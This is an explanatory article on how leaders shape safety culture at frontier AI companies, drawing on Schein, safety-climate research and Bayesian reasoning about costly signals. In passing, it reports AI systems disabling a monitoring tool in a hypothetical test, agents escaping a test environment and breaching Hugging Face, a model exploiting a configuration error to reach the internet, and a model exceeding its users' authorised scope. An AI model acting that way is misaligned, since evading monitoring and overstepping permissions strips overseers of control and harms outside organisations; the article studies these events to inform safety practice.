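# Leadership and organisational culture in responsible AI development

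## Culture, leaders and responsible AI: the basic ideas

Organisational culture consists of the assumptions, values and habits that members of an organisation share and teach to newcomers. In a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI), it affects how hard staff look for dangers in their product, whom they tell when they find one, and whether the company ever postpones a release because of it. Founders and executives shape this culture by what they notice, fund, delay and reward.

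Suppose an evaluator at an AI company tests a new model for dangerous behaviour two days before its launch. In three of forty test runs, the model switches off a monitoring tool that it had no permission to touch. This may be a fluke of her set-up. She could write to the head of the product that evening and ask for a week's delay, put the result in an appendix and leave it for the next version, or change the set-up and run the test again, half hoping that the problem goes away. No written rule covers this case, so she thinks of how the chief executive spoke about a colleague who held up a release last spring, and guesses from things like this what her leaders would want. She will act on that guess, though it may be wrong.

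### Three levels of culture

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined culture in *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops while learning to cope with the outside world and hold itself together. The group teaches these assumptions to new members as the right way to perceive, think and feel because they have "worked well enough to be considered valid". An observer can study this pattern at three levels of visibility.

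Artefacts are the surface level of a culture, which a visitor can see or hear: the office layout, the way people dress, the stories they tell. Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, includes charters and organisation charts. One example is the safety and risk committee on the board of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Schein warned that artefacts are easy to observe but hard to decipher. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, for example, but the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Mayan ones were also temples. Similarly, an outsider who knows only that a board committee exists cannot tell whether it can stop a launch or does little more than hear presentations.

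Stated values are the level below artefacts, and consist of the reasons and ideals that people give when asked. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said safety and not business pressure must determine how fast his company moves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made almost the same promise when his company's shares began trading in November 2026. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Because the heads of two rival companies state the same value, their statements cannot help predict which of them would delay a launch for the evaluator.

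Stated values can also shift with the audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the prospectus Anthropic had written for investors a few weeks before Amodei's message was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". This is one reader's judgement, but the gap he describes is common. Schein gives the example of Hewlett-Packard, which preached teamwork and consensus while engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

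Underlying assumptions are the deepest level of culture, and members no longer notice that they hold them. Schein recognised them by how people react when an outsider raises the subject. They refuse to discuss it, or treat the questioner as ignorant or mad. According to Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, described a possible example in November 2026. He complained of "lazy thinking" in the AI industry, by which he meant the belief that superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best humans in virtually every field) is inevitable and that the only problem left is to build it safely. If the evaluator's colleagues share this belief, they will see no point in a delay, because they will expect another company to get there anyway. They will ask her how to fix the fault by Thursday without ever asking whether to launch.

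Wang's remark is an executive's impression of a whole industry, not a study of any company's staff, and he did not say whether it applies to Meta. Schein's test is whether a belief is beyond discussion, and a belief that a senior executive can attack in public does not yet meet it.

Schein's account of how a value becomes an assumption is important for AI. When a leader first proposes something, the group treats it as one person's opinion. If the group tries it and it keeps working, members come to share the belief and eventually forget that it was ever open to debate. This is a sensible way to learn about advertising, which is Schein's example, but it works poorly for rare disasters. If a company cuts its testing short on five launches and suffers no harm, its staff will conclude that short testing is enough. But a hazard that occurs in one launch in a hundred has about a 95 per cent chance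 of not appearing in any of those five.

Beliefs about morals or uncontrollable events may not be testable in this way. Schein wrote that group members instead confirm these beliefs to one another, and that anyone who rejects them risks exclusion from the group.

### Norms, formal structures and responsible development

A norm is an unwritten rule about expected behaviour, which people enforce through approval and disapproval. For example, a team might have a norm that nobody raises new problems in launch week. A newcomer can usually discover a norm by breaking it. Schein places norms between the artefacts and the deep assumptions.

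A formal structure, by contrast, is a written rule, office, budget or body with defined powers. Examples include boards, reporting channels and release gates (checks a model must pass before the company may release it). The norm about launch week influences the evaluator through what her colleagues will think of her, whereas a release gate works through what somebody has the authority to do, whatever the colleagues think. Anthropic's safety committee is a formal structure and also an artefact in Schein's scheme, which sorts things by how visible they are, not by what powers they carry.

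Responsible AI development means looking for foreseeable harms, weighing them against benefits and letting them change what is built or released. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since a company can look for harms, document them and still launch on schedule. The word "responsible" gives little guidance by itself. It appears in Anthropic's legal purpose, for example. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found copies of the company's incorporation papers, in which the founders undertook in 2021 to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions replaced that last phrase with humanity's long-term benefit. Neither wording is specific enough to determine what the evaluator should do about her three runs.

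### Safety culture and safety climate

The term safety culture comes from the nuclear industry. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term that year in its report on the review of the accident. People began using the term widely before it had a clear definition, so the group supplied one in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). It defined safety culture as the set of traits and attitudes, in an organisation and its workers, that makes the safety of nuclear plants "an overriding priority" and ensures that each safety issue gets the attention its importance warrants. By 2016 the IAEA had widened the definition from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general, according to the glossary in ICRP's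 *Safety culture* (2019).

The advisory group called safety culture "attitudinal as well as structural". Managers must supply a framework of clear responsibilities, enough staff and money, and an internal unit that scrutinises safety independently. Staff must respond to it with alertness and judgement, because good procedures are not enough when people follow them mechanically. The group expected every organisation to answer, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves.

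The IAEA's definition of safety culture puts safety first, ahead of production and project schedules where necessary, so by this standard an organisation that puts safety second has no safety culture. Other definitions are looser. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail-safety body, lists several, including "the way we do things around here", and concludes that no universal one exists. For AI companies, whose priorities are in dispute, it is more useful to define safety culture neutrally, as the part of an organisation's culture that determines how much attention hazards get when they compete with other goals. Under this definition, every company has a safety culture, and its quality can be assessed.

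Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how much priority safety really has, and it can be measured by survey. A researcher could ask everyone in the evaluator's department whether management would back a delay over a result like hers. If most said no, the climate would be poor, whatever the company had published about its values. The survey would not show why they thought so. Schein treated climate as an artefact, a surface product of underlying assumptions, and warned against inferring those assumptions from artefacts. An outside researcher with access to the company can measure climate in a few weeks, but uncovering the assumptions takes long acquaintance or patient questioning of insiders.

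### The companies and their present leaders

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The five that matter most here had the following leaders in early December 2026.

- **OpenAI**, which makes ChatGPT, has Altman as chief executive, as Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) confirms, and Greg Brockman as president.
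- **Anthropic** has Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.
- **Google DeepMind**, Google's AI laboratory, has had Koray Kavukcuoglu at its head since August 2026, when he succeeded the co-founder Demis Hassabis, as Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* notes.
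- **Meta** has Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive, and Wang, who joined in 2025, leads its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, as News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports.
- **xAI**, which makes the Grok models, is under Elon Musk, whom Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* also names as chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX.

### Why leaders' influence is unusually large

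Leaders influence culture in every industry. The IAEA's advisers wrote, "Policies promoted at a high level create the working environment and condition individual behaviour." This was their shared view as experts, not a measured effect. Several circumstances make leaders' influence stronger in AI companies.

Most of these organisations are young. Schein argued that most solutions in a new group come from its founders, and that members find their own only as the group ages and they share more experience. He expected very young companies to have weak cultures because their people have not yet been through enough together. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and still has all seven of its founders. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, the company describes its culture in its prospectus as a key to its success and warns that competition, departures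 of senior staff or very fast growth could erode it. Google and Meta are much older, but Meta's AI division is not. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts a podcast in which Zuckerberg and Wang described how the division grew out of a single phone call between them.

Some founders also hold control that shareholders cannot take away. Anthropic's seven founders jointly own one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The share keeps this power even if the founders give away nearly all their other stock (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The founders do not choose the whole board, however, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but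 has pared gains since*, 2026).

A founder's control over a company can help or harm safety. If investors cannot remove the founder, he or she can delay a launch for safety reasons even at great expense, but can also stop caring about such delays. Founders do not control every AI developer. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, for example, but Google owns it.

In nuclear power, the IAEA's advisers put legislation at the top level, where it sets the national basis for safety culture and is backed by a regulator. AI companies face few binding rules. When the industry signed a safety pact with President Trump in autumn 2026, a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page called it voluntary. OpenAI has complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. In an essay summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), it gives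 the example of September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, at what it called a real competitive cost. That is the company's own account of its motives. But where no law requires such a pause, it happens only if a company's leaders choose it.

Finally, the gravest risks fall mostly on people outside the company. Anthropic, for example, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nuclear plant staff and pilots, by contrast, are themselves in danger when something goes wrong. Catastrophic harms from AI are also rare or still in the future, so daily work seldom reminds anyone of them. An engineer who skips a test will probably never meet anyone hurt as a result. With so little feedback from accidents, staff have to get their sense of the danger elsewhere, and the nearest source is what their leaders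 appear to care about.

The evaluator's two days raise three questions about all these companies. The first is how what leaders pay attention to becomes a norm that she and her colleagues follow when no leader is in the room. Schein called the actions that bring this about "embedding mechanisms". The second is how an employee's concern reaches someone with the power to decide, and what stops it from getting there. The third is whether a good culture is enough without formal structures, or whether, when a launch is worth enough money, only a written rule and someone with the authority to enforce it can withstand the pressure to launch.

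## How leaders' attention becomes a shared norm

Leaders' attention becomes a norm in five steps. A leader attends to something, and staff notice, infer the leader's real priority, adjust their own work, and eventually correct one another. This sequence combines Schein's account of how leaders teach a culture with research on safety climate by Dov Zohar, an organisational psychologist at the Technion in Israel.

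Suppose the head of research at the evaluator's company opens every Monday review with the launch date and the benchmark scores. He has nothing against safety work, but he asks about it last, when half the room has left. People notice the order and mention it to colleagues who were not there. After a few weeks, most of them conclude that the launch date matters more than anything else. The evaluator moves her results from the second slide to the appendix because nobody has ever asked about them. Then a newcomer raises an odd test result four days before a launch, and a colleague takes him aside to say this is the wrong week for it. From then on, the norm no longer depends on the head of research, because the newcomer learned it from a peer and will probably teach it to the next recruit.

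Staff can also learn the wrong lesson from a leader's behaviour, or none. If a chief executive postpones a launch over a safety finding but tells the company that the chips arrived late, staff learn nothing about safety from the delay. Staff also see only a small part of a leader's day. A head of research who has already read the safety results at home may ask only about dates in meetings, and staff may conclude that dates matter more to him. Schein observed that leaders often do not know which signals they are sending, and that staff spend a lot of effort deciphering leaders whose signals conflict.

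Most employees watch their own manager more closely than the chief executive. Zohar and Gil Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Study of Safety Climate*, surveyed work groups in manufacturing plants and found that a company's overall safety climate affected workers' behaviour entirely through the climate of their own group. Groups in the same company differed because supervisors had some freedom in how they applied the official procedures when safety and production conflicted. If AI companies work the same way, an evaluator whose team lead protects her testing time may work under a different norm from a colleague on another team.

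### Schein's six primary embedding mechanisms

Schein listed six ways leaders teach a culture, which he called primary embedding mechanisms: what they regularly attend to, measure and control; how they react to crises; how they allocate resources; how they act as role models and coaches; how they give out rewards and status; and whom they recruit, promote and expel. He considered organisation charts, procedures, rituals and statements of philosophy secondary, reinforcing a culture only when they agree with what leaders do.

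The examples below all come from OpenAI, about which reporters have published many accounts from current and former staff. They show what each mechanism looks like at an AI company, but not how OpenAI's staff as a whole understood these events.

Schein thought that staff learn most from what a leader consistently notices, but also from what the leader ignores. In the months before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two employees emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. This account comes from a New York Times report, whose opening Marcus (2026) reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.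 The newspaper had seen the messages but did not name the employees.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to the company's technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nothing public shows that those staff knew about the executives' emails, and they may have had good technical reasons for continuing. But a norm about schedules would have its effect on quick judgements like theirs.

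**Reaction to crises.** People are anxious in a crisis and watch their leaders closely, so Schein expected them to learn more from it than from ordinary weeks. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident and announced new security protocols. An engineer who joined the company that August immediately learned that training can stop, while colleagues who had been there in June had also seen an evaluation continue after an alert.

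OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping control of AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the team was "struggling for compute". According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he also wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Breaking such a promise is risky because staff can check it against the computing time they receive.

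Leaders can also move resources toward security. In August 2026 OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one unnamed person cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Those engineers had to stop other work, and their colleagues would have noticed.

**Role modelling.** Thibault Sottiaux, the senior executive who oversees product development at OpenAI, made that reassignment and later took charge of securing the company's internal systems. Engineers who build products would expect a head of security to work on security, but when the head of product does it, they see their own boss treat it as part of their job.

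Leaders also set an example by how frankly they talk. OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and later reporting suggested that it did so because he had allegedly misled its members. Transformer noted that a subsequent investigation found his "conduct did not mandate removal". If staff believe that their leaders are not fully honest, they have less reason to report bad news plainly themselves. There is no public evidence of how many OpenAI staff believed this of their leaders.

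Leaders also show what they value through rewards and status, including pay, promotion and celebrations. In July 2024 the Washington Post quoted an OpenAI employee who said that the company had planned the launch party for its GPT-4o model before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. *Openai safety concerns agi*, Techyes' copy of an article from The Verge, reports that a spokesperson said the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety. Another representative, whom the Post did not name, admitted that the company had squeezed the safety review into a single week and was rethinking how it did such reviews. A launch party honours the people who ship a model, but few companies hold a party for an evaluator who has stopped a launch.

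**Recruitment and removal.** In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI publicly denied this, saying that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over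 alleged "breach of trust"*).

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and perhaps most of the company's employees cannot either. Staff can therefore misread a dismissal. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, a colleague who knows only that three people worked with METR and then lost their jobs may decide to answer METR's emails more slowly. To prevent that, a company has to tell its staff enough about the offence to show how it differs from ordinary safety work, but confidentiality may forbid this.

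OpenAI also changed its organisation chart, which is one of Schein's secondary mechanisms. It broke up the team that had assessed catastrophic risks from its models and moved the work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* pointed out that many security organisations have moved the same way and called it an improvement, because analysts then sit beside the engineers. The article's concern was the loss of a named team that was responsible for judging whether a model was too dangerous and could be held to account. On Schein's view, staff will learn little from the new chart itself and more from what happens when an analyst inside a product team first objects to that team's launch.

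### What staff learn from trade-offs

Zohar argued that employees judge the priority of safety by what happens when it conflicts with other goals. On a quiet day a supervisor can favour safety, speed and low cost all at once, so workers cannot tell which he puts first. When the schedule slips and he tells the crew to skip an inspection, they see him put speed ahead of safety. A single skipped inspection may have a special reason, so workers look for a pattern. Zohar therefore distinguished the priorities a company declares from those its managers enact, and held that safety climate reflects the enacted ones.

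A costly signal is an act that reveals a priority because it requires a sacrifice that someone without that priority would be unlikely to make. Bayes' rule, which gives how much new evidence should change a belief, shows why the sacrifice matters. All the probabilities in the following example are invented.

The evaluator is unsure whether her company's leaders put safety first when it costs them something, and gives the idea a probability of 0.50. Then the chief executive makes a speech about safety. If the leaders do put safety first, she would expect such a speech with probability 0.95. If they do not, she would still expect it with probability 0.85, since nearly every chief executive in the industry makes one. Her new belief is

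0.50 × 0.95 / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.85) = 0.53.

Suppose she sees the company delay a profitable launch over a test result instead of hearing a speech. She thinks leaders who put safety first would do this with probability 0.6, and others with probability 0.1. Her belief that the company's leaders put safety first rises to 0.86. A month later, the leaders override a serious warning. She would expect this with probability 0.1 if they put safety first and 0.5 if they do not.

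| What the evaluator sees | Probability if leaders put safety first | Probability if they do not | Her belief before | Her belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech about safety | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| A costly launch delay instead | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| A warning overridden after the delay | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

How far each event moves her depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. The ratio is about 1.1 for the speech and 6 for the delay, so it would take sixteen speeches to move her as far as one delay. Even that overstates the effect of speeches, because it counts each one as new evidence, and a sixteenth speech by the same person adds little. The ratio for the overridden warning is one to five, so a company can quickly lose most of the benefit of a costly delay by overriding one warning.

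Speeches still have some value. If the chief executive says nothing about safety, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.15, and the evaluator's belief falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Leaders may all talk about safety because leaving it out would hurt them much more than mentioning it helps.

Real employees do not calculate like this, and they start with different assumptions. A cynic who thinks engineering problems are the real reason for most launch delays might put the second probability for the delay at 0.4, and would move only from 0.50 to 0.60. Two honest colleagues can therefore disagree more after watching the same event than they did before.

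*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) also suggests that declared values carry little information. About 85 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had a section on corporate culture on their websites, and the values they named most often included innovation, integrity and respect. The study found no relation between the values a company proclaimed and how well it performed. It also used surveys in which employees rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words". Companies whose employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical performed better.

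The study measured financial performance, so it provides no direct evidence about accidents. It is also correlational, and employees may simply think better of their bosses when the company is thriving. Publicly traded firms in the study were less able to sustain integrity as a value, which is relevant to any AI company that goes public.

### Measuring safety climate

Because safety climate consists of shared perceptions, researchers have to measure both how highly team members rate the priority of safety and how much they agree with one another. Each member rates statements such as "Management here would delay a launch over a serious safety finding" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The team's mean rating is the level of its safety climate.

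For agreement, researchers often use an index called r_wg, which Lawrence James and colleagues introduced in 1984:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the team's answers, and σ² is the variance expected if people chose at random, with every answer equally likely. On a five-point scale, σ² is (5² − 1)/12 = 2. r_wg is 1 if everyone gives the same answer, because s² is then 0, and it is 0 if the answers vary as much as random ones would.

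Two teams of five people can have the same mean score of 3 but differ in how much their members agree. If the members of one team answer 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the variance is 0.5 and the r_wg is 0.75. If the members of the other answer 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5, the variance is 1.5 and the r_wg is 0.25. Researchers commonly treat an r_wg of 0.70 as the minimum for speaking of a shared climate, so only the first team has one, though it is lukewarm. Members of the second team may have seen different events, or interpreted the same ones differently, and they will probably give a newcomer conflicting advice about whether to speak up in launch week.

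A team in which everyone gives the lowest rating, 1, has perfect agreement (r_wg = 1) but a terrible safety climate. The ratings and r_wg both depend on honest answers, and people who fear for their jobs may not answer honestly unless they trust that the survey is anonymous.

*Measuring AI Leadership* (Akben and Coyne, 2026) divides leadership in work with AI into 36 kinds of behaviour and measures each with three questions. One is "Costly Ethical Enforcement", which means enforcing ethical limits even when that requires a sacrifice, and another is "Public Role Modeling". Akben and Coyne tested the questionnaire's structure on 601 leaders, 198 of whom answered the part on ethics and accountability. They found that the questionnaire as a whole helped predict outcomes such as security and risk management, beyond what related measures predicted.

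Akben and Coyne's tool is promising, but it does not yet measure safety climate at an AI developer. They sampled leaders, but climate depends on what their subordinates perceive. They also measured behaviour and outcomes at the same time, so their results cannot show that enforcement that requires sacrifices reduces risk. Finally, they studied leadership in work that uses AI, a category that includes many companies that will never train a model.

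### Experiments with supervisors

To find out whether leaders' behaviour changes climate, researchers have to change the behaviour and see what follows, as Zohar did in industrial workplaces. Surveys alone cannot show this effect.

*Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002) reports an experiment in which interviewers repeatedly asked workers about recent exchanges with their supervisor. Each week, supervisors received a figure, calculated from the answers, showing how often they dealt with safety. Their managers received the same information and used it to make clear that safety had a high priority. Supervisors who received the feedback talked about safety more often, while those in comparison groups, who received none, did not change. In the groups with feedback, minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and safety climate scores improved. These gains lasted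 through the period after the intervention.

This closely resembles the five steps. Managers started to attend to something, supervisors noticed, and workers changed what they did. But supervisors got both information about themselves and pressure from above, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

Zohar and Polachek (2014) ran a randomised field study with a lighter intervention. Supervisors in the experimental group received two individual feedback sessions over twelve weeks on how well they combined safety and productivity in their daily conversations with workers, while a control group received none. Seven to nine workers per supervisor reported what the supervisor had said in their most recent exchange. The researchers compared questionnaires from eight weeks before and eight weeks after the intervention. Safety climate and teamwork improved in the experimental group, as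 did safety audit scores, which the researchers measured independently of the questionnaires. Climate and audit scores stayed the same in the control group. Workers' reports of their own safe behaviour improved in both groups, so the feedback cannot fully explain that improvement.

Two conversations with a supervisor take little time, and the supervisors changed only what they said. This seems to conflict with the idea that words carry little information, but the kind of words probably matters. A supervisor who says on a busy morning "we need forty units today, and nobody reaches into the press to clear it" has told workers how to handle a conflict between output and safety that will arise within the hour. They can check by lunchtime whether she meant it, whereas employees can seldom test a chief executive's speech about the future of humanity in this way.

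The meta-analysis *Workplace Safety* (Christian et al., 2009) statistically combined earlier studies and found that a work group's safety climate was more strongly associated with accidents and injuries than any other factor examined. But *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus et al., 2010) found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Climate also predicted later injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. Among the components of climate, staff's perception of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

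So part of the link between climate and accidents comes from accidents affecting climate. After an injury, workers see their managers as less committed. The experiments show that supervisors also influence climate, at least over a few months.

### From workplace injuries to AI harms

These studies all depend on frequent events, such as minor factory injuries, which happen often enough for a researcher to see an improvement within months. Catastrophic AI failures are much rarer. If two companies each launched 200 models, and the chance of a disaster per launch was 1 in 100 at the careless company and 1 in 200 at the one with the better culture, the careless company should expect two disasters and the careful one should expect one. But there is about a 39 per cent chance that the careful company would, by luck, have at least as many disasters as the careless one. An outsider could not reliably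 tell from the record which culture was better, and no company will launch 200 frontier models soon.

The finding by Beus and colleagues makes this worse, because if injuries lower a company's climate scores, the absence of injuries may raise them. An AI company that has avoided accidents for five years by luck could get excellent results from a staff survey and credit its culture for the good record.

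People in the factories also agreed on what a safe act was, such as wearing earplugs. But competent people may disagree about whether the safe response to the evaluator's three bad runs is a delay, a patch or more runs. A leader can make staff take safety as seriously as possible without teaching them which response is safe. The experiments also changed the behaviour of supervisors in daily contact with their crews. They did not test whether a founder's decision about a launch worth billions influences how an engineer three levels down behaves.

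However, AI companies do have some frequent events they can count. By late October 2026, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company could count such incidents by team, give some team leads weekly feedback on how they respond to alerts, and compare their teams with those whose leads got no feedback, much as Zohar did with injuries. Fewer small incidents would be a benefit in itself, but would not prove that large ones had become less likely, since a catastrophe may have different causes from an everyday breach.

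### The pauses and the shelved release of 2026

In 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic chose to slow down several times. In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, as eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October, after using teams of agents to look for ways out of their own restricted environments.

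These pauses took money and time, but staff can learn about their leaders' priorities from them only if leaders who cared little about safety would have been less likely to pause. After a break-in reported in newspapers all over the world, even those leaders would have had reasons to stop, including lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leaders who put safety first would pause in that situation with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.5. The evaluator's belief that her leaders put safety first would rise from 0.50 to 0.64, well short of the 0.86 she reached after a delay nobody had forced.

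The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October public release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the scope its users authorised. The company acted on its own test results before the model had harmed any customer, and gave up the revenue from a launch. This is close to what the evaluator would want her own leaders to do with her three runs. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny, and an agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so a purely commercial management might also have held it back.

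Staff accounts of the period before the pauses are much less favourable. OpenAI employees told Wired in August 2026 that pressure to ship had crowded out safety. The Indian Express, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that employees had complained about security to top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, made the same complaint about the whole industry under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions "show that program doing its job".

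The warnings that executives allegedly brushed aside mostly came before July 2026, and the pauses came after it. OpenAI's leaders may have changed their priorities because of what happened that summer. They may also have kept the same priorities but faced greater consequences for ignoring a hazard, now that the press and governments were watching. Either explanation fits the pauses. If their priorities did change, they would be more likely to act on a warning that draws no outside attention, such as an email to an executive about weak monitoring.

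OpenAI's conduct since then gives staff mixed evidence. It let METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, examine its internal systems. In October they published several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified the fixes. A company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to allow the examination. But OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his two colleagues at about the time it resumed training, and Korbak says the dismissals were over how he had dealt with METR.

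Which of these events employees remember probably depends on where they work. An infrastructure engineer whom Sottiaux moved to security in August has seen the company spend substantial sums on protection. A safety researcher who sat near Korbak saw a security guard walk him out. If both filled in a climate survey, one might answer 5 and the other 1, and the average of 3 would not describe either person's experience.

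## What founders build in at the start, and how long it lasts

Staff learn their leaders' priorities from events they witness, but they also take for granted some things that were settled before they joined. A founder imprint is a feature that a company acquires at its founding and keeps after the conditions that produced it have changed. If the founders of an AI company fear what AI could do, and hire and organise people accordingly, their concern might still affect a launch ten years later, even in a department they have never visited. Sociologists have tested how long such imprints last, but in young companies of other kinds.

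### Stinchcombe's argument

In a 1965 handbook chapter, the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that founders can build only with what their time offers, such as its technology, capital and workers. According to the summary in Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*, the forms they start with often persist despite efforts to change them. A later reprint, *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), starts from the premise that the history of a type of organisation determines part of its present structure. The term for this persistence, "imprinting", comes from biology, where it describes how a gosling follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching. According to the encyclopedia entry *Imprinting*, considerable historical evidence supports Stinchcombe, because organisations from the same period and region are disproportionately similar.

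Stinchcombe gave three possible reasons why an old organisational form survives. It may still be the best one for its purpose, people may have acquired interests and beliefs that protect it, or the organisation may face no competitor with a better form. A laboratory that publishes its research and releases products only when its scientists feel ready can keep those habits for years if nobody else is selling anything. Once a rival starts selling, a lack of competition no longer explains why the habits survive.

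His argument was about eras more than individual founders. DeepMind started in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, when there were few AI products to sell and laboratories competed mainly for researchers, many of whom wanted to publish. xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek both started in 2023, months after ChatGPT reached a mass market. Some differences between the two pairs may therefore reflect when the companies started much more than what their founders believed.

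### The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies

Researchers need many companies from the same time and place to isolate what individual founders contribute. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), James Baron and Michael Hannan began the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies (SPEC) in 1994 and studied high-technology start-ups in Silicon Valley. Baron, Burton and Hannan examined 100 of them in *The Road Taken* and found that founders had started with different blueprints for treating and managing staff.

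Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, then asked what happened when firms abandoned these blueprints. The sample had grown to 173 firms with at least ten employees, nearly all no more than ten years old when interviewers first visited in 1994 or 1995. The interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. Two researchers independently classified the answers by what attached staff to the firm, how the firm chose them and how it controlled their work. These dimensions allow 36 combinations, but most founders' answers fell into or close to five.

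| Blueprint | What attaches staff | How the firm chooses them | What controls their work | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture | 34% |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 13% |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 11% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | The boss in person | 7% |
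| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 6% |
| None of these | Varied | Varied | Varied | 30% |

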